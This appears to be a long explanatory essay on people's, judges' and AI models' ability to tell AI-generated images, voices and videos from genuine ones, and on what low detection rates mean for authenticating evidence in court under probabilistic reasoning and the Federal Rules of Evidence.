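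A forger can choose the generator, so the weakest detection rates matter more than the average. The generators also made every picture from scratch, whereas someone who wants a refund for a laptop usually has the laptop and can photograph it, then use an AI tool to add a crack to the screen. Microsoft's players did badly on partly edited photographs like this, so the 65% is probably too high for such edits.

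### Real receipts that looked fake

Participants rejected 51.3% of the real receipts and lists as fake, the highest false alarm rate for any category (119 judgements, 95% confidence interval 42% to 60%). They missed comparatively few of the synthetic receipts, 29.1%. With damaged electronics, they made more errors on the fakes, missing 43.1% of them and rejecting 31.2% of the real pictures.

Across the ten categories, people tended to miss fewer fakes where they rejected more real photographs. This looks more like a response bias that changes with the subject than a difference in skill, because greater skill with a subject would have reduced both kinds of error. People seem to have been suspicious of receipts and trusting of electronics. They rejected at least 27.5% of the real photographs in every category.

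Participants' written reasons help explain how they judged the receipts. They examined the print, but the condition of the paper also made them suspicious. One participant rejected a real receipt because it was "warped, not a clean rectangle", and another thought that the creased and blurred parts didn't join up naturally. Real receipts often crease and curl, and their text can be badly aligned. Tan and colleagues conclude that telling people to look for strange text would not help, and that people need to learn what ordinary imperfections look like. Participants wrote 98% of their reasons in Chinese, so receipts from another country might also have looked odd to some of them.

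These errors could matter a great deal in a small claim, where a crumpled receipt may be the buyer's only proof of purchase. A seller who called the receipt a fake would be speaking to people already inclined to agree.

### Viewing conditions and missing context

The website showed pictures no more than 450 pixels high and did not let participants zoom in. Tan and colleagues wanted to imitate online dispute services and insurance portals, but a judge could enlarge an exhibit. It isn't clear how much enlarging it would help. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US intelligence analysts could zoom in and take as long as they liked over each image, and they averaged 72%. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger pool from which the researchers drew those images.

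In another respect, the website made the task easier than a real dispute would, because participants saw files that nobody had forwarded through a messaging app or printed and scanned. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people's accuracy fell consistently once images had been sent over the internet or re-digitised. In the same experiment, people recognised 58.3% of AI-generated images of everyday scenes but only 39.6% of those showing more sensitive, high-stakes situations, which is discouraging for serious cases.

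Tan and colleagues' participants also had no testimony or case file, and did not know who had submitted a picture or why. Like most of the online volunteers, they knew that some pictures might be AI-generated.

### Confidence and time

Participants in the Montreal experiment were more often right when they felt surer. Their accuracy rose from about 30% on answers they rated 2 for confidence to 82% on answers they rated 7. A pilot with 17 people had shown a similar pattern, with 90.7% accuracy at the highest confidence level. Tan described the pilot in a blog post also called *Can You Trust What You See?*

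But participants were also much too confident. Tan and colleagues treated a rating of 1 as a pure guess, with a 50% chance of being right, and 7 as complete certainty. The average rating of 5.18 therefore corresponds to an expected accuracy of about 85%, 20 percentage points higher than participants' actual accuracy. Even those who rated themselves completely certain were wrong nearly one time in five.

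Slower answers were less accurate. The fastest fifth took about 12 seconds and were right 72.0% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time. Participants chose how long to spend and probably spent longest on the pictures they found hardest, so this doesn't mean that looking longer makes people worse. In the experiment that Kellogg Insight described, where the researchers set the viewing time, people did better with ten seconds than with one. A few extra seconds may help people notice an obvious flaw, while taking much longer may mainly be a sign that they can't find one.

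Practice without feedback didn't help either. Participants scored 63.2% on their first five pictures and 64.2% on their last five.

### Four AI models on the same photographs

Tan and colleagues also gave all 1,400 pictures to four general-purpose AI models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. None of them called a single real photograph synthetic. But their detection rates ranged from only 32% for GPT-5.1 to 58% for Gemini 3 Flash, and they missed most of the fakes from the stronger generators. Gemini 3 Pro recognised just 7% of the pictures from Google's own Gemini-3-Pro-Image. (Three programs that other researchers had built to detect AI images did worse still, catching at most 9.2% of all the fakes.)

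On an even mixture of real and synthetic pictures, like the one people judged, the models would have scored between 66% and 79%, compared with people's 65%. Their actual overall accuracy was lower, between 42% and 64%, because six sevenths of the pictures they judged were synthetic.

In this test, every picture that a model labeled synthetic was synthetic. A sample of 200 real photographs can't prove that the false alarm rate is zero, since a true rate of 0.5% could easily produce no errors in a sample of that size. Still, a "synthetic" label would be good evidence against an exhibit, while a "real" label would be much weaker evidence of authenticity because the models also gave it to most of the convincing fakes.

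The models' confidence ratings were misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5 but only 29% of the time when it gave a 7, probably because it gave high ratings when it called pictures real, and most of the pictures weren't. A judge who asked such a model about an exhibit could easily be misled by a confident "real".

Tan and colleagues suggest combining people with models because the two tend to fail on different pictures. People's correctness on each picture had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.34 with any one model's, while the models' correlations with each other were 0.66 to 0.84 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Using several models adds little, because all four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times the share that Tan and colleagues would expect if the models erred independently.

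On 18.8% of the pictures, people were right when most of the models were wrong. On 10.4%, the models were right when most people were wrong, and on 15.2% both groups were wrong. Each group could sometimes have corrected the other, but a court still has to decide which to believe when they disagree.

The weak correlation between people and models is also weaker evidence than it seems that they have difficulty with different pictures. The comparison covered 999 pictures, about 800 of them synthetic, but people made only about 1,300 usable judgements of the synthetic ones. Many pictures therefore had only one or two human judgements, and a single person's answer is partly luck. This luck lowers the correlation even if the same pictures are difficult for both people and models. Pictures from the same three generators were the hardest for both.

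About one in five of the participants' written reasons appealed to everyday experience, which rarely appeared in the models' output. For example, all four models classified a synthetic picture of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes as real, with high confidence. One participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes.

Newer models are better at detecting synthetic images, at least of faces. By the summer of 2026, the leading models had overtaken young adults at spotting AI-generated portraits, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). But one of the three best models tested that June accepted a synthetic portrait as real with a stated confidence of 95 out of 100.

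### A test that included judges

Wang and colleagues tested an assumption, which underlies the Federal Rules of Evidence, that the people who decide authenticity can distinguish genuine from synthetic media, or at least know when their judgement is unreliable. They call this assumption the "authentication illusion". They asked 1,783 adults to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated.

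Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text. They too often accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video and text as fabricated. Participants with legal training did no better than the others.

"Significantly" here means that the difference is unlikely to be due to luck, though it may be tiny. If 1,783 people each judge 28 items, they make almost 50,000 judgements, enough for an average of about 49.5% to count as significantly worse than chance. The abstract gives no percentages but describes the shortfall as modest.

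People score reliably below 50% on an even mixture of real and fake items only if something misleads them, such as real clips that look stranger than the fakes. This can easily happen when there are few items. If Wang and colleagues divided the 28 items equally among the four media, each medium had seven, and two odd-looking genuine clips could have pulled down the whole score for video. Having 1,783 participants doesn't solve this problem, because they all saw the same clips.

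An uneven mixture of real and synthetic items could have the same effect, and seven items can't be split evenly. Suppose four of seven text passages were genuine and participants answered "AI-generated" 60% of the time, whatever they read. They would score 48.6% even though the genuine passages looked no more artificial to them than the others.

The video results are therefore uncertain evidence that jurors would reject a genuine clip. Viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment doubted real clips less often than synthetic ones.

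### Why only one group beat chance

The two studies overlap only on still images, and there they disagree.

| | Tan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 136 lay volunteers | 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students |
| Items | 20 per person, from a set of 1,400 photographs | 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts |
| Accuracy on still images | 64.8% | At chance |
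| Commoner error on still images | Neither | Accepting synthetic images |
| Confidence | Higher confidence went with more correct answers | Little guide to accuracy |

One possible reason is that Tan and colleagues left out the "unsure" answers. But if participants had had to guess on those pictures and got half right, their accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point, to 64%.

Dropouts may have raised the average score in the Montreal experiment. Of the 205 people who started, 69 gave up before the end, and they may have been the ones who found it hardest. Even on the pessimistic assumption that all 69 would have scored no better than chance, the average would have been about 60%, still well above 50%.

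The choice of generators explains more. People recognised fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus and Hunyuan-Image-3.0 fairly easily. The average detection rate for the other four generators is about 54%, which gives an accuracy of about 59% on an even mixture of real and fake images. With only the hardest generator, accuracy would be 56%. If Wang and colleagues picked convincing images from strong generators, a score near 50% would be unsurprising. Pavão's users averaged 54% on images he had selected for realism.

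The most likely explanation is therefore that the items were difficult, which would also fit the tendency of Wang and colleagues' participants to accept synthetic images. The pictures may also have differed in subject. People can use what they know about food to judge a photograph of spoiled food, but that knowledge doesn't help them judge a portrait of a stranger.

### Whose confidence to trust

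The studies measured different aspects of confidence, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be true. Tan and colleagues compared individual answers and found that people were more often right about the pictures they felt sure of. Wang and colleagues compared kinds of media and found that people were most confident about the kind they judged worst. Someone can be more confident when he is right about a photograph and still wrongly believe that he judges video better than photographs. Wang and colleagues also found that participants became less confident after doing the task, but this drop had little to do with how well each person had done.

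In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the difference was much larger for faces than for voices (0.79 compared with 0.27 on a standardised scale). The researchers concluded that people had limited insight into their accuracy with faces and extremely limited insight with voices. A witness who is certain that a recording is the defendant's real voice may therefore deserve less trust than one who is equally certain about a photograph.

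Easy fakes may also have made confidence look like a better guide to accuracy in the Montreal experiment than it would be in court. The 82% accuracy at the highest confidence level includes pictures from generators whose work nearly everyone recognised. If a party submits only very convincing fakes, jurors will see fewer that they can confidently and correctly identify.

The evidence is mixed on whether more confident people are better at detecting synthetic media, which usually matters when jurors disagree. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* includes a new analysis of data from 1,667 people, apparently the participants in Kim and Kim's portrait test. More confident people tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.379. Postiglione and colleagues found no such link when they asked about confidence before the test.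 A juror's claim that they can always spot synthetic media therefore gives the others little reason to defer to them.

### Whether judges have a better eye

In *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0*, Delfino (2025) argues that judges are better suited than jurors to decide whether a recording is authentic, partly because their training and experience help them resist reasoning errors. In one study that Delfino cites, 15% of judges accepted a fallacious argument about DNA evidence, compared with 49% of mock jurors. In another, 167 federal magistrate judges were as prone as lay people to some biases, including hindsight bias, but less prone to others.

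These studies are about reasoning, and a person can reason well about evidence and still be unable to see that a photograph is fake. Delfino also cites a review of 22 deepfake experiments in which average accuracy was 63.3%, but the review covers people in general and doesn't compare judges with jurors.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly and found no advantage from legal training. This is unsurprising, since law schools don't teach students to examine shadows in photographs or breathing sounds in cloned voices. But "legal training" covers both first-year students and experienced judges, and the abstract doesn't give separate results for judges or say how many took part. If there were only a few, the average for everyone with legal training could hide a difference between judges and the rest of the group.

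The difficulty of the test may be a bigger problem than the number of judges. Even thirty judges would have made 840 judgements, enough to detect an advantage of ten percentage points on the items they saw. But if the items were so hard that almost nobody could beat chance, any advantage from better training would have been hard to detect. A fairer test would use fakes that some people recognise and others miss, such as the pictures from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image in the Montreal experiment.

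Members of other professions have also struggled to identify synthetic material, even in their own fields. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such experiments. In one, university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones. In another, experienced reviewers had difficulty distinguishing AI-written summaries of shoulder and elbow surgery research from real ones, although only eight took part. Both groups knew far more about the material than a judge usually knows about an exhibit.

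Experience with images seems more useful. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, people who worked with images professionally were better than others at identifying where a picture came from. Kamali and colleagues tested intelligence analysts and found that, before any training, those with some digital forensics experience averaged about 74% and those without it averaged 63%. Each group had only about ten analysts, and those with more than a year's experience did no better than those with less.

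Kamali and colleagues then gave the analysts a 30-minute lesson. An expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, pointing out problems such as malformed hands, plastic-looking skin, impossible objects and inconsistent shadows. After the lesson, the analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the improvement came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14 points. In several earlier experiments, training helped people catch fakes but also made them reject more real pictures.

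The real images in the lesson may explain the difference. Kamali and colleagues chose images with ordinary blemishes, such as compression marks and uneven focus, to teach the analysts that a blemish doesn't prove a picture is fake. The Montreal participants needed a similar lesson about creased receipts. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, showing people a few examples also improved their accuracy on both AI-generated and real images.

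Expecting the same gain in court would be risky. The analysts took the second test straight after the lesson, and the improvement was statistically clear only for portraits. The experiment took place in 2024, and newer generators leave fewer of the flaws the lesson described.

Neither experiment supports letting untrained judges decide by eye. Training is still a better reason than natural ability for giving judges the decision. Delfino points out that judges could learn about deepfakes through their continuing education and use what they learn in many cases, while a court would have to train a new jury for every trial. Wang and colleagues also want judges to decide well-founded challenges, but with routine technical checks and expert help.

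## What a detection rate is worth as proof of authenticity

A juror who studies a disputed photograph and decides that it looks genuine has some reason to believe that it is. The detection experiments make it possible to calculate how strong that reason is. The method comes from legal probabilism, which uses probability theory to analyse how courts weigh evidence. Legal probabilism remains a minority view among legal scholars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), and many of its critics object to deciding verdicts by calculation. The calculations below only work out how much one look at an exhibit should change a correct reasoner's confidence that it is genuine.

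### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often people accept genuine items with how often they accept synthetic ones:

likelihood ratio of "looks real" = share of genuine items accepted ÷ share of synthetic items accepted

The first share is 100% minus the false alarm rate, and the second is 100% minus the detection rate.

Imagine 200 disputed photographs, of which 100 are genuine and 100 are fake. A viewer accepts 60 of the genuine ones and 30 of the fakes, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Before the viewer looks, the odds that any one photograph is genuine are 100 to 100, or even. Among the 90 that the viewer accepts, they are 60 to 30, or 2 to 1. If the pile had held 150 genuine photographs and 50 fakes, the odds would have started at 3 to 1. The same viewer would have accepted 90 and 15, which is 6 to 1. The odds double each time, whatever they were at the start:

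odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

This formula is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Textbooks call the odds among accepted items "posterior" and the odds in the whole pile "prior". In any pile of G genuine items and F fakes, the number of genuine items accepted is G × (share of genuine accepted), and the number of fakes accepted is F × (share of fakes accepted). Dividing the first number by the second gives the formula. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, so odds of 6 to 1 give 6/7, or about 86%.

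At chance level, people accept real and synthetic items as authentic equally often, so the ratio of the two acceptance rates is 1 and acceptance is no evidence of authenticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a child abuse case in which a prosecutor shows that only 3% of non-abused children rock back and forth, as the child in question does. If 3% of abused children also rock, the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

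A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds that a clip is genuine unchanged, and those odds may already be high. If a bystander's testimony has made a clip 95% likely to be genuine, a juror who can't judge it by eye should still think it 95% likely. Poor detection rates are therefore no reason to think that a particular exhibit is probably fake.

### The measured rates as evidence

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, a Montreal experiment with photographs from civil disputes, participants accepted 64.2% of the real pictures and 34.6% of the synthetic ones as real. A real picture was therefore about 1.86 times as likely as a synthetic one to be accepted (0.642/0.346). Someone who started with even odds that a picture was real, and then judged that it looked real, should raise the probability from 50% to 65%.

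Participants accepted 51.5% of the fakes from the strongest generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image. For that generator, the ratio falls to 0.642/0.515, or about 1.25, so a participant's acceptance raises an even chance that a picture is real to 55%. This estimate uses only about 200 judgements of the generator's pictures, so with sampling error the true ratio could be anywhere from roughly 1.1 to 1.4.

A judgment that a picture looks fake is just as weak as evidence. Participants judged 48.5% of those fakes and 35.8% of the real pictures to be fake, so this judgment should lower a 50% probability that a picture is real only to about 42%.

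The table applies the same calculation to other experiments. Its last two columns show how a judgment of "looks real" changes a starting probability of 50% or 90%.

| Experiment | Genuine items accepted | Synthetic items accepted | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues, all media | 64.6% | 61.2% | 1.06 | 51% | 90% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video made from text | 64% | 57% | 1.12 | 53% | 91% |
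| Tan and colleagues, strongest generator | 64.2% | 51.5% | 1.25 | 55% | 92% |
| Barrington and colleagues, cloned voices | 67.4% | 39.2% | 1.72 | 63% | 94% |
| Tan and colleagues, all generators | 64.2% | 34.6% | 1.86 | 65% | 94% |
| Kim and Kim, portraits | 86% | 15% | 5.7 | 85% | 98% |

Only the portraits give a ratio that could settle a real disagreement, and Kim and Kim did not pick out the most convincing fakes.

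The kind of exhibit matters less than the generator, except for receipts. Across the ten categories in the Montreal experiment, participants called real exhibits real from about 1.6 times (damaged electronics) to 2.2 times (damaged cars) as often as they called fake ones real. But they called fake receipts fake only 1.4 times as often as they called real ones fake, compared with 2.4 times for defective products. A seller who tells a small claims judge that the buyer's receipt looks fake has therefore offered very little evidence that it is.

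A confident judgement deserves more weight. The most confident participants were 82% accurate. If that accuracy held equally for real and synthetic pictures, they would be about 4.6 times as likely to call a real picture real as to call a synthetic one real. However, easy fakes probably inflated their accuracy.

A forger can also make many attempts and submit the best. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali et al., 2025), the public's accuracy on hand-picked fakes ranged from 32% to 99% depending on the image. The images collected about 900 answers each on average, so chance can't explain the lowest score. Viewers accepted real photographs 74% of the time and that fake 68% of the time, so they were only about 1.1 times as likely to accept a real photograph. If one attempt in ten were as convincing as that fake, twenty attempts would give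 a forger an 88% chance of at least one such image, though the forger would still have to recognise it.

### Nobody knows how many exhibits are fake

There is no reason to think that half of all exhibits are fake, so suppose instead that one in ten is, and that every fake comes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Out of 1,000 exhibits, 100 are fake. A juror as accurate as the Montreal participants would call about 49 of those fake, along with 322 of the 900 genuine exhibits. An exhibit that the juror calls fake therefore has about a 13% chance of being fake (49 out of 371), barely higher than the 10% chance for any exhibit before the juror looks at it.

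The juror needs to know what share of the exhibits that look fake really are fake. That share is the 13%, which is easy to confuse with the detection rate of 48.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same confusion about blood and DNA matches as the prosecutor's fallacy, and calls neglect of the starting probability the base rate fallacy.

The base rate is the share of exhibits of a given kind that are synthetic. Nobody has measured it, and court records can't supply it, because a successful fake goes into the record as a genuine exhibit. Where a starting probability is unknown, legal probabilists try a range of values and see whether the conclusion survives. For the strongest generator, it doesn't:

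| Share of exhibits that are fake | Chance that one that "looks real" is genuine | Chance that one that "looks fake" is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 13% |
| 30% | 74% | 37% |
| 50% | 55% | 58% |

Each result is close to what the base rate alone implies. By contrast, the encyclopedia describes a paternity case in which a genetic match was about 1,100 times more likely if the man was the father than if he was not. That match made paternity at least 90% likely for any starting probability above about 0.8%, so the parties did not need to agree on a starting probability.

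The base rate of fakes among challenged exhibits also differs from the rate among all exhibits. Opponents often know whether a recording is real because they were there, so a challenge would be strong evidence of fakery if only honest opponents raised challenges. But people also have reasons to attack genuine recordings. Delfino (2025), in a suggestion to the federal rules committee, lists cases in which parties alleged fakery. In one, a convicted man said that a pornographic image that led to a longer sentence was a deepfake. In another, a defendant suggested that Facebook posts showing him were fake. The list does not show what share of the allegations were true.

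Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of recordings are fake, and that opponents challenge 80% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine recordings. About 14% of challenged recordings are then fake. If the deepfake defence becomes popular and opponents challenge 20% of the genuine recordings, that figure drops to about 4%, even though 1% of all recordings are still fake.

### Twelve people looking at the same clip

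If jurors' mistakes are independent, a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror when each juror is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time. Suppose eleven jurors, an odd number to avoid ties, vote on whether an exhibit is real. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time. If each is right only 48.5% of the time, as the Montreal participants were about the strongest generator's fakes, the majority is right about 46% of the time.

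The same eleven jurors would do much better on real pictures. If each accepted 64.2% of them, a majority would accept 84%. A majority verdict of "real" would then be about 1.55 times as likely for a real picture as for a fake from the strongest generator. If the picture had a 50% chance of being real beforehand, that verdict would raise the chance to 61%, a small gain for eleven people over the 55% that one juror's opinion gives.

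Actual jurors would gain less from a majority vote, because they all look at the same exhibit and a good fake fools many of them at once. Participants in the Montreal study caught 65.4% of all the fakes, and eleven independent jurors with that success rate on every fake would catch 86% by majority vote. But the 65.4% is an average of easy and hard generators. If the majority's success rate is calculated separately for each generator, it is nearly 100% for the two weakest, 80% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, and between 46% and 57% for the other three. These rates average only 73%, even if jurors' mistakes are independent within each generator.

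*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups of problem-solvers, proves that as a group grows, its error rate settles at the probability that shared circumstances push the typical member's chance of being right below 50%. Milder correlation mainly reduces how much each additional member helps. If each pair of voters has a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters do about as well as ten independent ones, and by the same formula eleven jurors are equivalent to between five and six independent ones.

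It is uncertain how similar jurors' impressions would be. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), crowd workers judged two collections of videos, and the majority answer got about 70% of the votes on one collection and 80% on the other. Twelve jurors who judged videos in a similar way would often start out split eight to four or nine to three. Some of the workers' agreement came from correctly noticing the same flaws, so it overstates how much they shared mistakes.

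Varied backgrounds among jurors can help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises work by Ladha showing that a majority can be more accurate when different groups tend to err in opposite directions, even if some voters know little. A juror who repairs phones and another who processes insurance claims might be fooled by different parts of the same photograph.

No jury, whatever its makeup, can find a flaw that isn't there. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) challenge the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a large enough group of independent, better-than-random voters is almost certain to be right. They point out that jurors have access to the facts only through the evidence. If ten jurors wrongly acquit a guilty man, the evidence was probably misleading, and the eleventh will probably acquit him too. In their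 model, a bigger jury is better at interpreting the evidence, but its accuracy can't exceed the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

Suppose, then, that a third of a forger's fakes have no visible flaw. Even twelve perfect observers would accept all the genuine exhibits and a third of the fakes. Their unanimous "looks real" has a ratio of 3, which takes even odds to 75% and no further. (Jurors talk before they vote, which these models mostly leave out.)

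### Recognising a voice or comparing two exhibits

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, and a witness who recognises a voice may be excellent at distinguishing the real speaker from another person but poor at distinguishing the speaker from a clone. In the first experiment by Barrington and colleagues, the typical listener said "same person" for 100% of pairs in which one real person spoke twice, 11.1% of pairs of different but similar-sounding people, and 83.3% of pairs that matched a real person with their clone. Because these figures are medians, they give only approximate likelihood ratios for "same person": about 9 if the alternative is another human speaker, and about 1.2 if it is a clone. If the odds are even before the witness testifies, the testimony raises the probability that the voice is the real speaker's to about 90% in an ordinary case of mistaken identity, but only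 to about 55% when the opponent alleges cloning.

Rule 901(b)(5) lets a witness identify a speaker by ear, which suits ordinary cases. But according to Wexler, Barrington and colleagues (2025) in *AI-Generated Voice Evidence Poses Dangers in Court*, a judge would arguably have to admit a recording even if the opponent had reliable forensic proof that it was a clone, because under the rule such an opinion "satisfies" the authentication requirement.

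A wife or close colleague might notice something wrong in a clone that these listeners, who were strangers to the speakers, missed. Lavan and colleagues think this is possible because people have detailed and robust memories of voices they know personally. People make more mistakes recognizing voices they know only slightly, but the rule treats both kinds of witness alike. Wexler and colleagues describe a father, Gary Schildhorn, who nearly paid a $9,000 bond after a call in what he took to be his son's voice. One frightened parent on the telephone is weak evidence about a calm witness in court, but his case shows that knowing a voice well doesn't always keep a listener from being fooled.

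Comparison by the factfinder under Rule 901(b)(3) has the same weakness, and the voice experiment is practically a test of it. Jurors who compare the man in an assault clip with undisputed footage of the defendant may reliably tell the defendant from a stranger of similar build, but a deepfake is made to look like the defendant, and the forger may have made it from the same footage the jurors are using. Comparison is more useful when it tests something the forger had less reason to copy, such as how the phone said to have recorded the clip usually records sound in that room.

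### Combining appearance with other evidence

Likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence multiply, so a jury that cannot tell real clips from fake ones by looking can still reach the right answer. Suppose a bystander would swear to a clip in 90% of cases where it was genuine and 15% of cases where it was fake. Her testimony has a ratio of 6 and raises the probability that the clip is genuine from 50% to 86%. A juror's judgment that the clip looks real, with a ratio of 1.25, then raises it only from 86% to 88%. The experiments measured judgments of appearance without testimony like the bystander's. Tan and colleagues warn that their accuracy figure is not an estimate for jurors or judges.

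Multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the exhibit is real. In People v. Collins (1968), California's Supreme Court reversed a conviction that rested partly on a mathematician's figure of 1 in 12 million. He had multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard and a moustache as though they were unrelated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a witness, a judge and twelve jurors all found a clip convincing, a court would make a similar mistake by counting their opinions as fourteen independent confirmations.

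Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone judging a recording by eye or ear avoids this problem. In the Virginia dispute over recorded telephone calls, the caller gave the name "Tyrone Jackson", and the party offering the recordings pointed out that this was the name of his opponent's former neighbour, according to EDRM's *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (2026). A forger might have known the name too, but could not have got it from a better voice clone. Scottish criminal law has a similar general rule that every crucial fact must have a second, independent source, according to a textbook quoted in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026).

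### How far appearance can meet each standard of proof

The sufficiency and preponderance standards both set the threshold at 50%. Against the strongest generator, one person's judgment can move an exhibit across that threshold only if the other evidence puts the probability that it is authentic between about 45% and 58%. Below that range, a judgment of "looks real" can't raise the probability to 50%, and above it, "looks fake" can't lower it to 50%. For the average fake in the Montreal experiment, the range is 35% to 65%.

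When a credible witness vouches for a recording, the sufficiency standard is easy to meet even if detection rates are low, because a reasonable juror could believe her. Low rates matter more when a party's only evidence that a clip is genuine is its appearance. A juror who gave the clip a 50% chance of being genuine before watching it would end at 55% and could find it genuine, while one who began at 40% would end at 45% and could not. The result depends entirely on the juror's initial estimate, for which the party has offered no evidence, so a judge would have good reason to require more. Low detection rates also weaken the case for admitting doubtful exhibits on the theory that jurors will spot the fakes.

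The preponderance standard does little unless the judge has learned something useful from a hearing or an expert, beyond how the exhibit looks. With the 1,000 exhibits of which 100 are fakes from the strongest generator, a judge who excluded whatever looked fake would keep out 49 fakes and 322 genuine exhibits. A judge who knew the base rate and reasoned correctly would exclude nothing, because an exhibit that looked fake would still be 87% likely to be genuine.

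That second judge would rely on a statistic about other people's exhibits, and many philosophers deny that a high probability based only on such a statistic is enough for a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as the problem of naked statistical evidence. The objection seems even stronger for authentication, where the proponent is supposed to offer evidence about the exhibit itself.

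Guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, but jurors need not be that sure of every exhibit. If a recording is the only serious evidence of the crime, though, doubt about the recording is doubt about guilt. The law sets no percentage. If 95% were enough, a jury starting from even odds would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 19. A judgment that the recording looks real has a ratio of only 1.25 against the strongest generator, so the other evidence would have to make the recording about 94% likely to be genuine by itself. Adding jurors wouldn't necessarily make the evidence sufficient. Dietrich and List prove that, depending on how demanding the threshold is, even a unanimous and arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt from the evidence it shares.

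A defendant's recording needs much less proof of authenticity than the prosecution's to affect the verdict. If a video would clear him and jurors think there is a 30% chance that it's genuine, they can't be more than 70% sure that he is guilty. A fake that most jurors distrust could therefore still lead to an acquittal, if the judge lets them see it.

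## The legal argument that courts rely on context, not appearance

If people can barely tell a good fake from a genuine recording by looking, a court needs other evidence to establish which it has. Two law review articles from 2026 argue that courts have always had to judge evidence that anyone could falsify, and have done so by asking where it came from, who vouches for it and whether it fits the other facts. If that is right, detection rates near chance matter much less at a trial than on a news feed.

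Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) make the argument more fully in *Deepest Fakes*, drawing on philosophy and legal history. *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by asking why people trust some kinds of evidence more than others. The law professors Rebecca Delfino and Maura Grossman and the retired federal judge Paul Grimm disagree and want new rules.

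### Starting from a perfect fake

Diamantis and colleagues start by conceding their opponents' worst case, a "deepest fake" that costs nothing to make and that no examination of its content, by eye or by software, can distinguish from a genuine recording. They expect such fakes because forgers can use each new detector to improve their generators. For example, researchers once caught deepfakes by their unnatural blinking, but deepfakes soon blinked normally. Cameras that cryptographically sign their files don't solve the problem, because a forger can point one at a screen playing the fake.

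Part of this reasoning is out of date, because Diamantis and colleagues assume that forgers use GANs, which learn by competing against a built-in detector. But a forger with a newer generator can still check each attempt with a detector and keep one that passes. The argument also doesn't depend on the prediction coming true, because courts that can cope with perfect fakes should be able to cope with flawed ones.

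A perfect fake video of a punch differs from a genuine one only in that the punch never happened. To find out whether the video is authentic, a court would first have to know whether the punch happened, which is what the video was supposed to prove. Diamantis and colleagues conclude that stricter tests of the recording itself can't work. In the probability calculations, "looks real" would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

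Diamantis and colleagues also take seriously the idea that nobody should believe any recording. They find doubts about recordings harder to dismiss than the philosopher René Descartes's doubts about the world, for which he imagined a demon that deceived all his senses. There is no evidence of such a demon, but deepfakes exist, and people in lawsuits have reasons to make them. Diamantis and colleagues propose treating a recording much like a statement by the person who offers it, and testing it in the same ways.

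### How courts came to accept lying witnesses

Testimony is the oldest form of evidence that anyone can fake. In the medieval ordeal of hot iron, an accused person carried the iron for nine paces. Three days later, the court unwrapped the person's hands and declared them innocent if the burns had healed cleanly. The Church withdrew its support for ordeals in 1215, and juries took over finding the truth.

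For centuries afterwards, courts spared jurors from choosing between conflicting sworn testimony. They preferred sealed documents and barred many witnesses they expected to lie, including the parties, their spouses, convicted criminals and atheists. Legislatures in Britain and America began to remove these bars in the 1840s. Now almost anyone may testify, and jurors decide whom to believe.

Jurors can't judge well whether a witness is lying just by watching. Diamantis and colleagues cite research in which people told truth from lies with about 54% accuracy, close to the 55.5% that Diel and colleagues found for deepfakes. Professionals whose work involves catching liars do little better. Courts manage by giving jurors more to go on than a face and a voice. The opposing lawyer cross-examines the witness, brings out reasons to lie and looks for conflicts with documents or other testimony, so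 jurors can notice contradictions even if they can't read a liar's expression.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that a 54% detection rate makes a kind of evidence useless, but it is weaker as proof that courts usually reach the truth. Courts have relied on testimony for centuries, but that doesn't show how often juries believe liars, and Diamantis and colleagues accept that cross-examination sometimes fails. Courts also haven't always admitted testimony freely. They long kept interested witnesses off the stand, which is closer to what some reformers want for doubtful recordings.

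### Paintings, photographs and bank cameras

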